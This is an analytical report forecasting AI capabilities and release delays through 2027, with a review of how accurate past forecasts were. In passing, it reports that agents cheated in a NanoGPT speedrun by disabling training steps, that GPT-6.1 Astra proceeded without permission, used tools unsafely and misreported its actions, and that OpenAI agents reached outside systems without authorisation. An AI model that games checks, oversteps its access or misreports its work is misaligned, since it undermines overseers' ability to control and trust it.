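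METR has also tested how far agents get without people. One of its experiments used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It introduced the *expenditure horizon*, the amount of spending at which an agent stops making progress more cheaply than a person. The Decoder reports that individual models had horizons in the low thousands of dollars, while all the human effort in the contest was worth an estimated $250,000. A $2,000 horizon would have to double about seven times to reach that sum.

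One reviewer praised a low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5 but dismissed most of the agents' other ideas as parameter adjustments. Some agents cheated, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish. METR concluded that agents working alone had contributed almost nothing to progress on NanoGPT. However, the newest models it tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and improvements to NanoGPT are hard to find because skilled people have already searched for them thoroughly. The result is consistent with Anthropic's, where the gains came from people working with AI.

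### When the loop would sustain itself

A longer forecast depends mainly on whether a research acceleration of 1.7 stays at that level or leads to further acceleration. In METR's *Notes*, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduce a July 2026 paper that models how AI may speed up AI research and whether this feedback could become strong enough to keep progress accelerating on its own.

The basic economics fit in a few lines. Imagine that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles the amount of research those chips can do in a month. Easy ideas go first, so each doubling of efficiency takes b times as much research as the one before. The time needed for each doubling then changes by a factor of

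b / 2

If b is 1.6, each doubling takes 20% less time than the previous one and progress keeps accelerating. If b is 2, the pace is constant. If b is 2.4, each doubling takes 20% longer, and progress slows even though AI does all the work.

Rodriguez describes what continued acceleration might look like, with two years of progress taking one year, then the same amount taking six months, three months and six weeks. Because each period is half as long as the one before, all the later ones together would fit into the year after the first. If efficiency rose threefold a year at the old pace, two years of progress would be a ninefold gain, and this sequence would require b to be about 1.6. With a b of 2.4, the second period would take almost 1.8 times as long as the first. Estimates of yearly efficiency gains range from twofold to fiftyfold, so nobody can tell whether b is 1.6 or 2.4.

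Partial automation makes the condition harder to meet. If AI and people each supply half of the research input, as in the formula for code, doubling AI's contribution raises the total only 1.4-fold, so the loop can sustain itself only if b is below 1.4. This limit rises towards 2 as AI takes over more of the work. A loop that fades out at one level of automation could therefore sustain itself at a higher one, so the share of research that Claude leads is worth following even though it is a poor measure of speed.

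This model leaves out the chips that companies keep buying, which can sustain the pace for some time even if b is above 2. It also leaves out a limit on the pace, which is that some experiments take a fixed amount of time. However quickly agents design the next training run, a three-month run still takes three months, and only about four would fit between December 2026 and the end of 2027 if each had to wait for the results of the last. Much of the feedback in that period would have to come from smaller experiments and from improvements made after pre-training, where a new model can start helping within weeks.

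## How pauses and restricted releases separate laboratory progress from what users get

Customers may wait months for a model that its developer's researchers are already using, and the released version may refuse tasks that the internal one could do. Anyone forecasting what a business can buy in December 2027 has to predict that delay as well as the models' progress.

### Adding the delay to a forecast

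The two quantities combine in one line:

deployed level today = internal level one delay ago

With a three-month delay, customers in December 2027 will be using what laboratories had finished by September. The next table shows how much the length of the delay matters. It assumes that OpenAI finished GPT-6 Astra three months before releasing it in September 2026, and that the laboratories keep up a steady pace from there.

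| Forecast for the end of December 2027 | Best internal model | Deployed, 3-month delay | Deployed, 9-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon, doubling every 3.6 months | 1,550 h | 870 h | 270 h |
| 50% time horizon, doubling every 7 months | 260 h | 195 h | 110 h |
| ECI, 15 points a year | 191 | 187 | 179 |

The column for a three-month delay repeats the earlier forecasts. Those forecasts start from Astra's release date, so they already include whatever delay Astra had. Subtracting three months would count that delay twice, so the forecasts need correcting only if the delay changes.

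Lengthening the delay before release from three months to nine cuts the time horizon of deployed models by a factor of 3.2 at the fast pace of progress and 1.8 at the slow one. Predicting the delay accurately therefore matters most for forecasts that assume the fastest progress.

While the delay is changing, customers see a different rate of progress from the one inside the laboratories:

pace customers see = laboratory pace × (1 − months added to the delay each month)

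If the delay before release grows steadily from three months to nine during 2027, customers will receive six months of laboratory progress in twelve. A trend fitted to release dates would show the doubling time rising from 3.6 to 7.2 months, although laboratory progress had not slowed. If the delay shrinks, as when a laboratory releases a backlog of finished models, progress will seem to accelerate.

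### The delays of 2026

In October 2025, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had prototypes but no complete internal system significantly more advanced than its public ones, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*.

The gap was easier to see by the following spring. In April, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software, according to WKNO's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The public got its first model of that class, Claude Fable 5, about two months later, but lost access after three days. Amazon researchers had reported a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities, and on 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic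 couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models worldwide. Fable 5 stayed off for 18 days, according to aicentral's *Reauthorized*. Reuters' *US close to allowing Anthropic to restore Fable 5 model, Axios reports* shows that some "trusted" American organisations got Mythos 5 back a few days before the public got Fable 5.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 over several weeks that summer. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.6*, only customers the White House had specifically approved could use it at first. Then, on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level on its risk scale. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding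 each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, and told the government in advance. Astra came out on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but never did. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, internal tests showed that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. OpenAI did release the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol. Customers waiting for a better Astra got GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, between two and a half and seven weeks after the planned release, depending on the intended date in October.

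The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. All three were still internal when METR published its findings on 5 November. Four days later, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2, which may have been one of them. The delay between training and release would be at most ten weeks if it was Model 4, or at least 14 weeks if it was Model 2.

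Most of these cases fit a delay of one to four months for the strongest models, though some of that time is ordinary testing after training rather than restraint. If the delay across the frontier rose from almost nothing in October 2025 to three months a year later, customers received nine months of laboratory progress over those twelve months. A public pace of 15 ECI points a year would then correspond to 20 points a year inside the laboratories, which could explain part of the difference between the steady public frontier and METR's finding at Anthropic. However, the near-zero delay in October 2025 is doubtful, because Altman was speaking only for OpenAI and made an exception for prototypes.

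Release dates also don't show how differently AI companies and outsiders use the same model. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much computing power to run their models as outsiders do. The number is a guess, but OpenAI's own spending on agents suggests that the gap is large.

### Paused training and blocked abilities

Delaying a release keeps a model from customers but doesn't change the model the developer has internally. Pausing training holds back the internal model too, and customers notice only when the next model is due. A developer can also release a model on time with some abilities blocked, so most customers lose nothing but a few never get the abilities they wanted. OpenAI did all three with Astra within a month.

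OpenAI paused some of the training of its most capable models twice in 2026, after its agents had reached outside systems without permission. The first pause lasted two weeks. The second lasted at most eleven days and ended on 1 October, according to the dates in an OpenAI post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). Even if progress had stopped completely during both pauses, a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would be only about 15% shorter than without them.

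The measures that followed the pauses may set OpenAI back more than the pauses themselves. OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold until 28 August, and wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays". It also began monitoring far more of its models' activity, which adds roughly 20% to the compute needed for whatever it monitors. A fixed compute budget therefore covers 17% less of that work. Training compute has historically grown fivefold a year, so this is a one-time loss of about six weeks of growth.

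OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, on a stored copy of part of the web. The company says that training doesn't need the internet but that a connection is useful for teaching models to browse, according to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026). If the change makes the models worse, the effect should therefore appear first in tests of web browsing and computer use.

The problems with GPT-6.1 Astra suggest that delays could grow as models improve. Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, described a trade-off between making a model more persistent and keeping it within its authority. An agent needs persistence to finish a week-long task, but a persistent agent is more likely to work around a restriction it should respect. Training that lengthens a model's time horizon may therefore also lengthen the time it takes to pass safety review.

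Abilities withheld from most users matter most for forecasts about cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that a version of Astra for approved security workers scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden cyber help, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*, GPT-6 Cyber had helped researchers find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, but in November OpenAI offered it only to selected partners and defenders at first. A cyber forecast for 2027 should therefore specify whether it covers the public, approved defenders or the developer's own staff.

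Safeguards can also interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks might stop tasks unrelated to security, particularly when an agent runs for a long time. Suppose a monitor wrongly stops an agent once in every 100 hours of running time, on average. A one-hour run will then finish without a false alarm 99% of the time, but a 100-hour run only 37% of the time. In ChatGPT or Codex, a person can review the action and let the agent continue, but when a program uses the model through OpenAI's API, the task ends. The model could thus have a much shorter time horizon for customers than for testers who run it without the monitor.

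What users have by the end of 2027 also depends on where in development a delay falls. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) separates research in sealed environments, internal deployment to employees, and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The company admits that its new requirements slow releases. If a model waits three months before external deployment, employees can still use it to build the next one, so AI research acceleration continues. A three-month wait before internal deployment slows that acceleration too, so the delay for customers eventually exceeds three months.

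### How soon another developer offers the same thing

One company's decision to hold back a model affects the whole market only until a competitor catches up. For someone who will buy from any developer,

effective delay = the smallest value of (months behind the leader + own release delay)

If the leading developer holds its models back for nine months, but a rival two months behind releases its own after three, customers get the leader's abilities from the rival after five months. If the rival also starts waiting nine months, the delay rises to nine months, or to eight if a third developer that is eight months behind releases its models immediately.

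The lead has changed often enough to keep the effective delay short. In Epoch AI's list of record models, it changed four times in less than ten months: Google took it from OpenAI in November 2025 and lost it in December, Anthropic took it in June 2026, and OpenAI regained it in September. On the Artificial Analysis index in November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and Gemini 4 Carbon 60, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). With three developers this close, customers probably lost little when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The lists cover only released models, so a developer could be further ahead in private.

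Capabilities also spread quickly from expensive models to cheaper ones. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on the same index, matching the flagship GPT-6 Astra, released eleven weeks earlier. Sol cost $1.01 per task, compared with $6.24 for Astra.

Open-weight models limit how long pauses and restricted releases can keep a capability from users. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run or modify them, and nobody can recall them. According to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, Chinese open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen trail the frontier, "but not by much", and cost far less. During the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic showed officials that the technique that had prompted the ban produced comparable results on American models and on Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model from Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious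 interest in this argument, but the Commerce Department lifted the ban.

The frontier gains about 1.25 points a month on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so an open model 10 points below it is about eight months behind. The model is probably further behind on unfamiliar work if its developer distilled it from a stronger one.

### Government review

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that lets developers give the government early access to their most capable models for up to 30 days. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. If a review adds its full length to the delay and time horizons double every 3.6 months, a 30-day review shortens the time horizon of deployed models by 17%, and a 90-day review would have shortened it by 43%. The reduction may be smaller because a developer can run its own safety tests during the review. It may also be larger because the 30 days come before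 access for "trusted partners", who may get the model before the public does.

Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out a licensing system. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) nevertheless expects participation to be close to compulsory in practice, because refusing could damage a company's reputation and invite national security scrutiny. The administration settled the details in August but had not published them by September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Its plan exempts lower-cost open models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026). Federal review could therefore delay every closed American model at once, while users could still turn to the exempt open models.

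The Commerce Department imposed the Fable 5 ban under its export powers, independently of the voluntary process, and no trend in earlier releases would have predicted it. A forecaster can allow for such events only by assigning them a probability. If, for example, the chance of an 18-day shutdown in a given year is one in two, the chance that a particular model is unavailable on 31 December is about 2.5%. A temporary ban is a small risk for a forecast about a single date but a larger one for a company that needs the model every day.

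Rules in US states or the European Union could make release dates differ from place to place, so a forecast should also specify the country. A national rule can have wider effects than intended, as it did for users outside the United States in June.

### Competition and the calls to slow down

Competition has shortened delays before. In December 2025, OpenAI paused non-core projects to get GPT-5.2 out after Google's Gemini 3, according to Storyboard18. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) points out that GPT-6.2 Astra came out eight days after Claude Fable 5.2 and a few days before Anthropic's stock market debut. Yet OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra under the same pressure, so competition doesn't always lead to a release.

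On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed. Trump had put off signing the executive order in May because he feared it would make American companies lose their lead over China. Other critics distrust the people who would control the delay. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use a role in choosing early users against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes him and notes that Anthropic was already in such a conflict with the Pentagon.

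Some supporters of a slower pace think that delaying releases doesn't address their main concern. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* explains that the incidents that worried them in July involved models the public never had. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the incidents to a new aeroplane falling on bystanders during a test flight. On this view, a long release delay could increase the risk, because the most capable systems would run for longer where few outsiders can examine them. OpenAI has asked for compulsory government tests before release, which would help with public models but not necessarily with internal ones. Large companies could also afford such tests more easily than small ones, and Chinese open models might lose access to the American market.

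If laboratories followed Amodei's proposal, their internal models would improve more slowly, and customers would notice the slowdown only after the delay between internal use and public release. But METR was working inside Anthropic when he published his essay, and it found the company's models improving about twice as fast as before. ETV Bharat draws the same contrast. A forecaster should give such statements little weight until a laboratory postpones a training run or a release.

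The effective delay for general abilities in 2027 seems most likely to be two to five months. Safety reviews are getting longer, at least at OpenAI, but three developers are close enough in capability that one can release while another waits. A nine-month delay across the whole market would require a binding agreement, a law or an accident serious enough to stop all three. For advanced cyber abilities, nine months is a cautious guess even without any of these, because the public may never get access to those abilities.

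## How accurate forecasts for 2025 and 2026 turned out to be

Many people made predictions about AI for the end of 2025 or 2026, and most of these can now be checked against the outcome. The results give a rough idea of how far off a forecast for the end of 2027 might be, and in which direction.

### Grading a forecast

A forecaster has to fix the question in advance, and also a *resolution rule* for which result counts as the answer. Otherwise almost any outcome can pass for a success. *METR Time Horizons*, for example, predicts that growth will probably slow "in 2026 or 2027", so nobody can call the prediction wrong before 2028.

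Manifold, a site where users bet play money on future events, has a question titled *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* The question's rule allows for a new METR task suite if it is a clear successor whose tasks are comparably difficult at each length. METR's November update has longer and more open-ended tasks, so someone will have to decide whether it qualifies, and people could disagree.

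For yes-or-no questions, forecasters usually calculate a *Brier score*:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

In its yearly forecasting survey, AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the danger from its models during 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the squared errors are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time, although two of the three forecasts were above 50%. AI Digest couldn't grade a fourth question,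 about persuasion, because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April.

Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen, is a separate test. A well-calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals contain the true value four times out of five. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. Someone who says 50% to every question is perfectly calibrated if half the events happen, but their forecasts don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

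### The survey for 2025

AI Digest's survey for 2025 collected forecasts from 421 people around the turn of the year. Most of those with experience in AI had five years or less, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Level when asked | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
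| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

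(Epoch AI corrected the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% after publication, and the share of intervals may still reflect the old figure.)

The benchmark forecasts look accurate partly because of luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast before the announcement was around 30% below the final result, and the median afterwards was around 10% too high. Combining the two groups gave a forecast of 40%, which was almost exactly right.

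The miss on Cybench was larger than it looks in percentages. In log-odds, forecasters expected a gain of 1.1 and the models gained 2.1. Based on the reasons respondents gave, Epoch AI thinks some relied on a feeling that the benchmark was hard instead of extending its trend. Others expected AI companies to keep quiet about high hacking scores to avoid scrutiny.

On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, the score of 80.9% was lower than forecast. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had held scores down, because it knew of analyses that put the error rate at 5% to 10%. OpenAI's later audit found a higher rate, enough to cap the score of a model that doesn't cheat at around 84%. If the cap is real, 80.9% was close to the highest possible score, and the forecasters' error came more from misjudging the benchmark than from misjudging AI progress.

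OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks use live web data, so the December models were not tested on the same benchmark that people had made forecasts about.

On average, 81% of the intervals for the five benchmarks contained the outcome, which is close to ideal calibration. For revenue, the figure was 58%. This is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it seems, because all the forecasters were predicting the same outcome, so one surprising year for sales made many of them wrong at once.

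The survey gave forecasters an outdated starting point for revenue, from August 2024, but that explains only part of the error. Many extrapolated growth of two to three times a year. Even tripling the correct December 2024 figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew 4.8-fold.

Cotra, who came third, writes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her forecasts were too high on almost every benchmark and far too low on revenue, which she put at $17 billion. She points out that people are usually thought to make the opposite errors, underestimating benchmark scores and overestimating how useful AI will be.

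### Forecasts for 2026

The 2026 results are provisional, because the year has a few weeks left and some measurements come from press accounts.

| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Question for 2026 | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | Nov–Dec 2025 | Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | 14% | at least 33% |
| METR staff | late 2025 | 50% time horizon above 16 hours | 68% likely | yes |
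| METR staff | late 2025 | 50% time horizon above 32 hours | 29% likely | probably yes |
| Manifold users | March 2026 | Doubling time of METR's horizons | about 3.9 months | about 3.6 months |
| Manifold users | March 2026 | Highest ECI score | about 172 | at least 167 |
| AI experts | Apr–May 2026 | 80% time horizon | 3.4 h | at least 3 h 6 min |
| Superforecasters | Apr–May 2026 | 80% time horizon | 3.5 h | at least 3 h 6 min |
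| General public | Apr–May 2026 | 80% time horizon | 3 h | at least 3 h 6 min |

(The Manifold forecasts are medians calculated from the odds on each range. The ECI odds come from Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* Both questions match ones in AI Digest's survey for 2026.)

The first row covers a test of hard programming problems, on which the experts' forecast was four years too late but only about three problems too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert did not expect the best score to reach 33% until the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached it almost immediately. However, a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and the forecast of 14% amounts to about two. The previous four leading models had each solved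 one problem, and together they had solved three different ones.

The experts' forecast for the 80% time horizon, 3.4 hours by the end of December, was also nearly reached within weeks. The longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) recounts that METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. The forecast implies a doubling time of about seven months, METR's rate for the whole period since 2019. A doubling time of four months would have given a forecast of 6.4 hours. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts on other subjects, did no better on this question than the AI experts.

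METR's own staff made a bolder forecast in an informal poll, where the average probabilities from ten or twelve of them implied a median horizon of a little over 20 hours. One reader objected at the time that this was far above the trend. If GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of about a working week, as the press reported of the tests by Kinniment and colleagues, both events in the poll happened and the staff's Brier score is 0.30. If the best horizon had stopped at 20 hours, the same two answers would have scored 0.09. Both questions depend on the best horizon, so the poll is little evidence of how good METR's staff are at forecasting.

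In January, Cotra forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours. She withdrew that forecast within two months, after METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by December, even if nobody could measure it. Measured in doublings, the midpoint between her two forecasts is 49 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week is below that, so her January forecast is still slightly closer. But if the November models have kept to a doubling time of 3.6 months, the best horizon is now about 65 hours and her revised forecast is closer.

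She has not needed to revise her forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index. She predicted a score of 169, based on the best score at the time, 154, and a recent growth rate of 15.5 points a year. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September.

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the company considers the goal met because its system can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI chose the target, the definition and the evidence. In October, its agents finished only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided, so someone who expected an intern to complete a day's work alone would have considered the goal unmet. Unlike a forecaster, a company can also put more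 people and chips behind its goal as the deadline approaches.

### Ten tasks

In January 2026, Cotra listed five tasks that she gave AI an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she put at about 20%. The tasks came in pairs, one easier and one harder, in video games, logistics, film, game design and mathematics. She graded them in mid-August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), with help from two AI models that sometimes disagreed.

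Of the easier tasks, AI had clearly done two. Claude Fable 5 finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours of play, and several systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A simple story game was probably within reach, a coherent four-minute film was close, and a child's birthday party was unclear. (She suspected that an agent could plan one, but only with more setup and expense than anybody wants to devote to a birthday party.)

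Agents had completed only one of the harder tasks, writing a publishable mathematics paper, and only in spirit. They had settled more than a dozen open questions, but when she posted about this on X, several people doubted that agents could explain their results well enough to write the paper. No agent had come close to organising a wedding for 100 guests.

If AI has done four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of the year, her probabilities will have been perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.16. She still thinks AI is passing these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she predicted, because it had reached so many by August, though grading the list only on 31 December would not show this.

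### What 65% of AI 2027's pace means

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming early in 2027 and becomes far more capable than people in every field by the end of that year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group concluded that progress on the quantities it had predicted was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

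The percentage is the speed of actual progress relative to the scenario's, not the share of predictions that came true. At 65%, progress that takes 21 months in the scenario would take 32, so the events it places in January 2027 would happen in December 2027.

The number also depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which mostly kept pace. To keep compute from dominating, the group averaged within each category and then across categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

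| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company at the end of 2025 | about $20 billion |
| $500 billion valuation in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of the others | 0 to 2 months |

The speed-up of research by AI got the lowest mark, at a pace of only 17%. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that this was mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of the starting level. When the group wrote the scenario, METR had not yet published its experiment in which AI tools slowed programmers down. The group later decided that AI's help at the end of 2025 was about what it had originally estimated for the start of the year, so the grade showed almost no progress even though the tools had improved a lot. The reply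 also said that revenue had since moved further ahead of the scenario and that valuations were about on track.

The group had two versions of its time-horizon prediction. The 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from its 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had shown readers on a graph, which contained an error. The forecast was about on schedule by the first version and 1.5 times too fast by the second, which is the one a critic would choose.

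Most of the scenario's qualitative descriptions of 2025 also held up, such as that agents would be impressive but unreliable. But the group admits that some were already true when it published the scenario.

The scenario can fairly be treated as a central forecast. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its overall timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. The authors were also good forecasters compared with others. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Thomas Larsen came 16th and Kokotajlo 41st out of 413 in the 2025 survey, though it lists only staff who agreed to be named.

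The scenario's prediction of AI research speed for the end of 2026 is proving much more accurate than its prediction of time horizons. It had AI making research 1.9 times as fast by then, and METR's estimates for Anthropic imply a factor of about 1.7, which is nearly as high. METR also gives a figure of 1.9 for the company's index, but that figure covers all causes and matches the scenario's only by coincidence. The scenario's central trajectory also had an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours. The ECI rule of thumb gives only about nine hours for autumn 2026, almost four doublings short. Naam calculates that the scenario's figure is more than 100 times too high when compared with real research tasks rather than tests.

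These two results are hard to reconcile with the scenario's reasoning, in which AI greatly speeds up research once it can do very long tasks alone. At Anthropic, much of the speed-up seems to have come earlier, from AI helping people.

### Who underestimated research acceleration

Forecasters who expected AI to speed up its own progress only modestly did badly in 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's team did not expect to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic.

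*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) cites a second, private estimate by Greenblatt, that AI had multiplied the labour going into AI research by 1.7. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, that would speed up progress by a factor of 1.3 (the square root of 1.7), which is the top of his range. METR's estimates imply that AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would require 2.9 times the labour. Greenblatt's error may be that he either underestimated how much AI helps researchers or overestimated how much a shortage of chips holds them back.

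He may also turn out to be right, because AI's contribution would be only about 1.2 at the low end of METR's range. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much came from AI.

Greenblatt has also overestimated progress. In early 2025 he saw reasonably strong arguments that the 50% time horizon might reach eight hours by that August, but GPT-5 reached a little over two. Later, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he gave powerful AI about a 6% chance of existing by early 2027, while Anthropic predicted that it would. The outcome will be known in a few months.

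### Is there a pattern?

The record only partly supports the common claim that forecasters underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate real-world effects. Experts and superforecasters underestimated scores on three older benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, according to earlier work by the Forecasting Research Institute, and their forecasts were too low again on hard programming problems and time horizons. But AI Digest's forecasters were about right on benchmarks, and Cotra was too high. Both were far too low on revenue, which reflects real-world use.

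Effects that depend on many people changing their behaviour or opinions have lagged behind forecasts more consistently. The public worried about AI less than forecasters expected, and nobody has had an AI agent plan their wedding. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists two of the few mistakes in Kokotajlo's much-praised 2021 forecast of 2026. He predicted a rise in AI propaganda that never came, and he expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022.

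The boldest public forecasts mostly overestimated progress. One gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* marks as false. It also marks Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single person as mostly false.

Trend lines did better than judgement on the Epoch Capabilities Index and, arguably, on time horizons. Someone who started from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, and used the three doubling times that METR published in January, would have predicted these values for early September 2026:

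| Doubling time | Period it describes | Predicted 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | since 2019 | 14 h |
| 131 days | since 2023 | 24 h |
| 89 days | since 2024 | 48 h |

The reported value of about 40 hours is closest to the fastest line. Cotra also started from a trend, the long-run line, which gave her slightly less than 20 hours for the end of December. She raised this to 24 because growth might have sped up, which brought her forecast closer to the reported value but still left it too low. Choosing among the three lines also took judgement, and in January the fastest one was based on the fewest models.

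Extrapolating past trends gave poor forecasts for revenue, where growth accelerated, and for FrontierMath, where the history consisted of one huge jump. After that jump, Epoch AI's reviewer had expected scores clearly above 50%. Extrapolation seems most useful when the series is long and the trend has already held through a few new models, as it had for the capability index.

### How little the record can prove

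All these cases come from two years and a handful of companies. The same few models determined the scores on all five of AI Digest's benchmarks, so one fast or slow year moves every answer in the same direction. The forecasters also aren't independent of one another. Cotra works at METR, and the AI Futures Project helped create the survey in which its own staff ranked well. Greenblatt's post on Anthropic's prediction thanks Cotra, Kokotajlo, Lifland and METR's Megan Kinniment for their comments.

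Survey designers also choose questions whose answers are in doubt. They have no reason to ask about a benchmark that is already saturated, or one where every model scores zero and nobody expects a change. They pick benchmarks on which scores are rising quickly, where a few months' difference in timing changes the score by 20 points. Errors on such questions are larger than on a random sample of things AI might do, and even an excellent forecaster will often have to give a probability close to 50%.

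Cotra's ten tasks involve another kind of selection. She notes that she chose them partly because they were easy to specify, which also tends to make them easier for AI. Some people she respects had told her the list was too optimistic, but she finds that AI is ahead of it.

Year-ahead forecasts of quantities without a ceiling have had large errors. The survey's median was too low by a factor of 1.9 on revenue and too high by a factor of 3.2 on public concern. Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour time horizon was too low by a factor of 1.7 if GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 40 hours. Three cases can't establish a typical error, but they suggest that an interval of 10% or 20% around a forecast of time horizons or revenue is far too narrow.

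## Building a forecast for 2027

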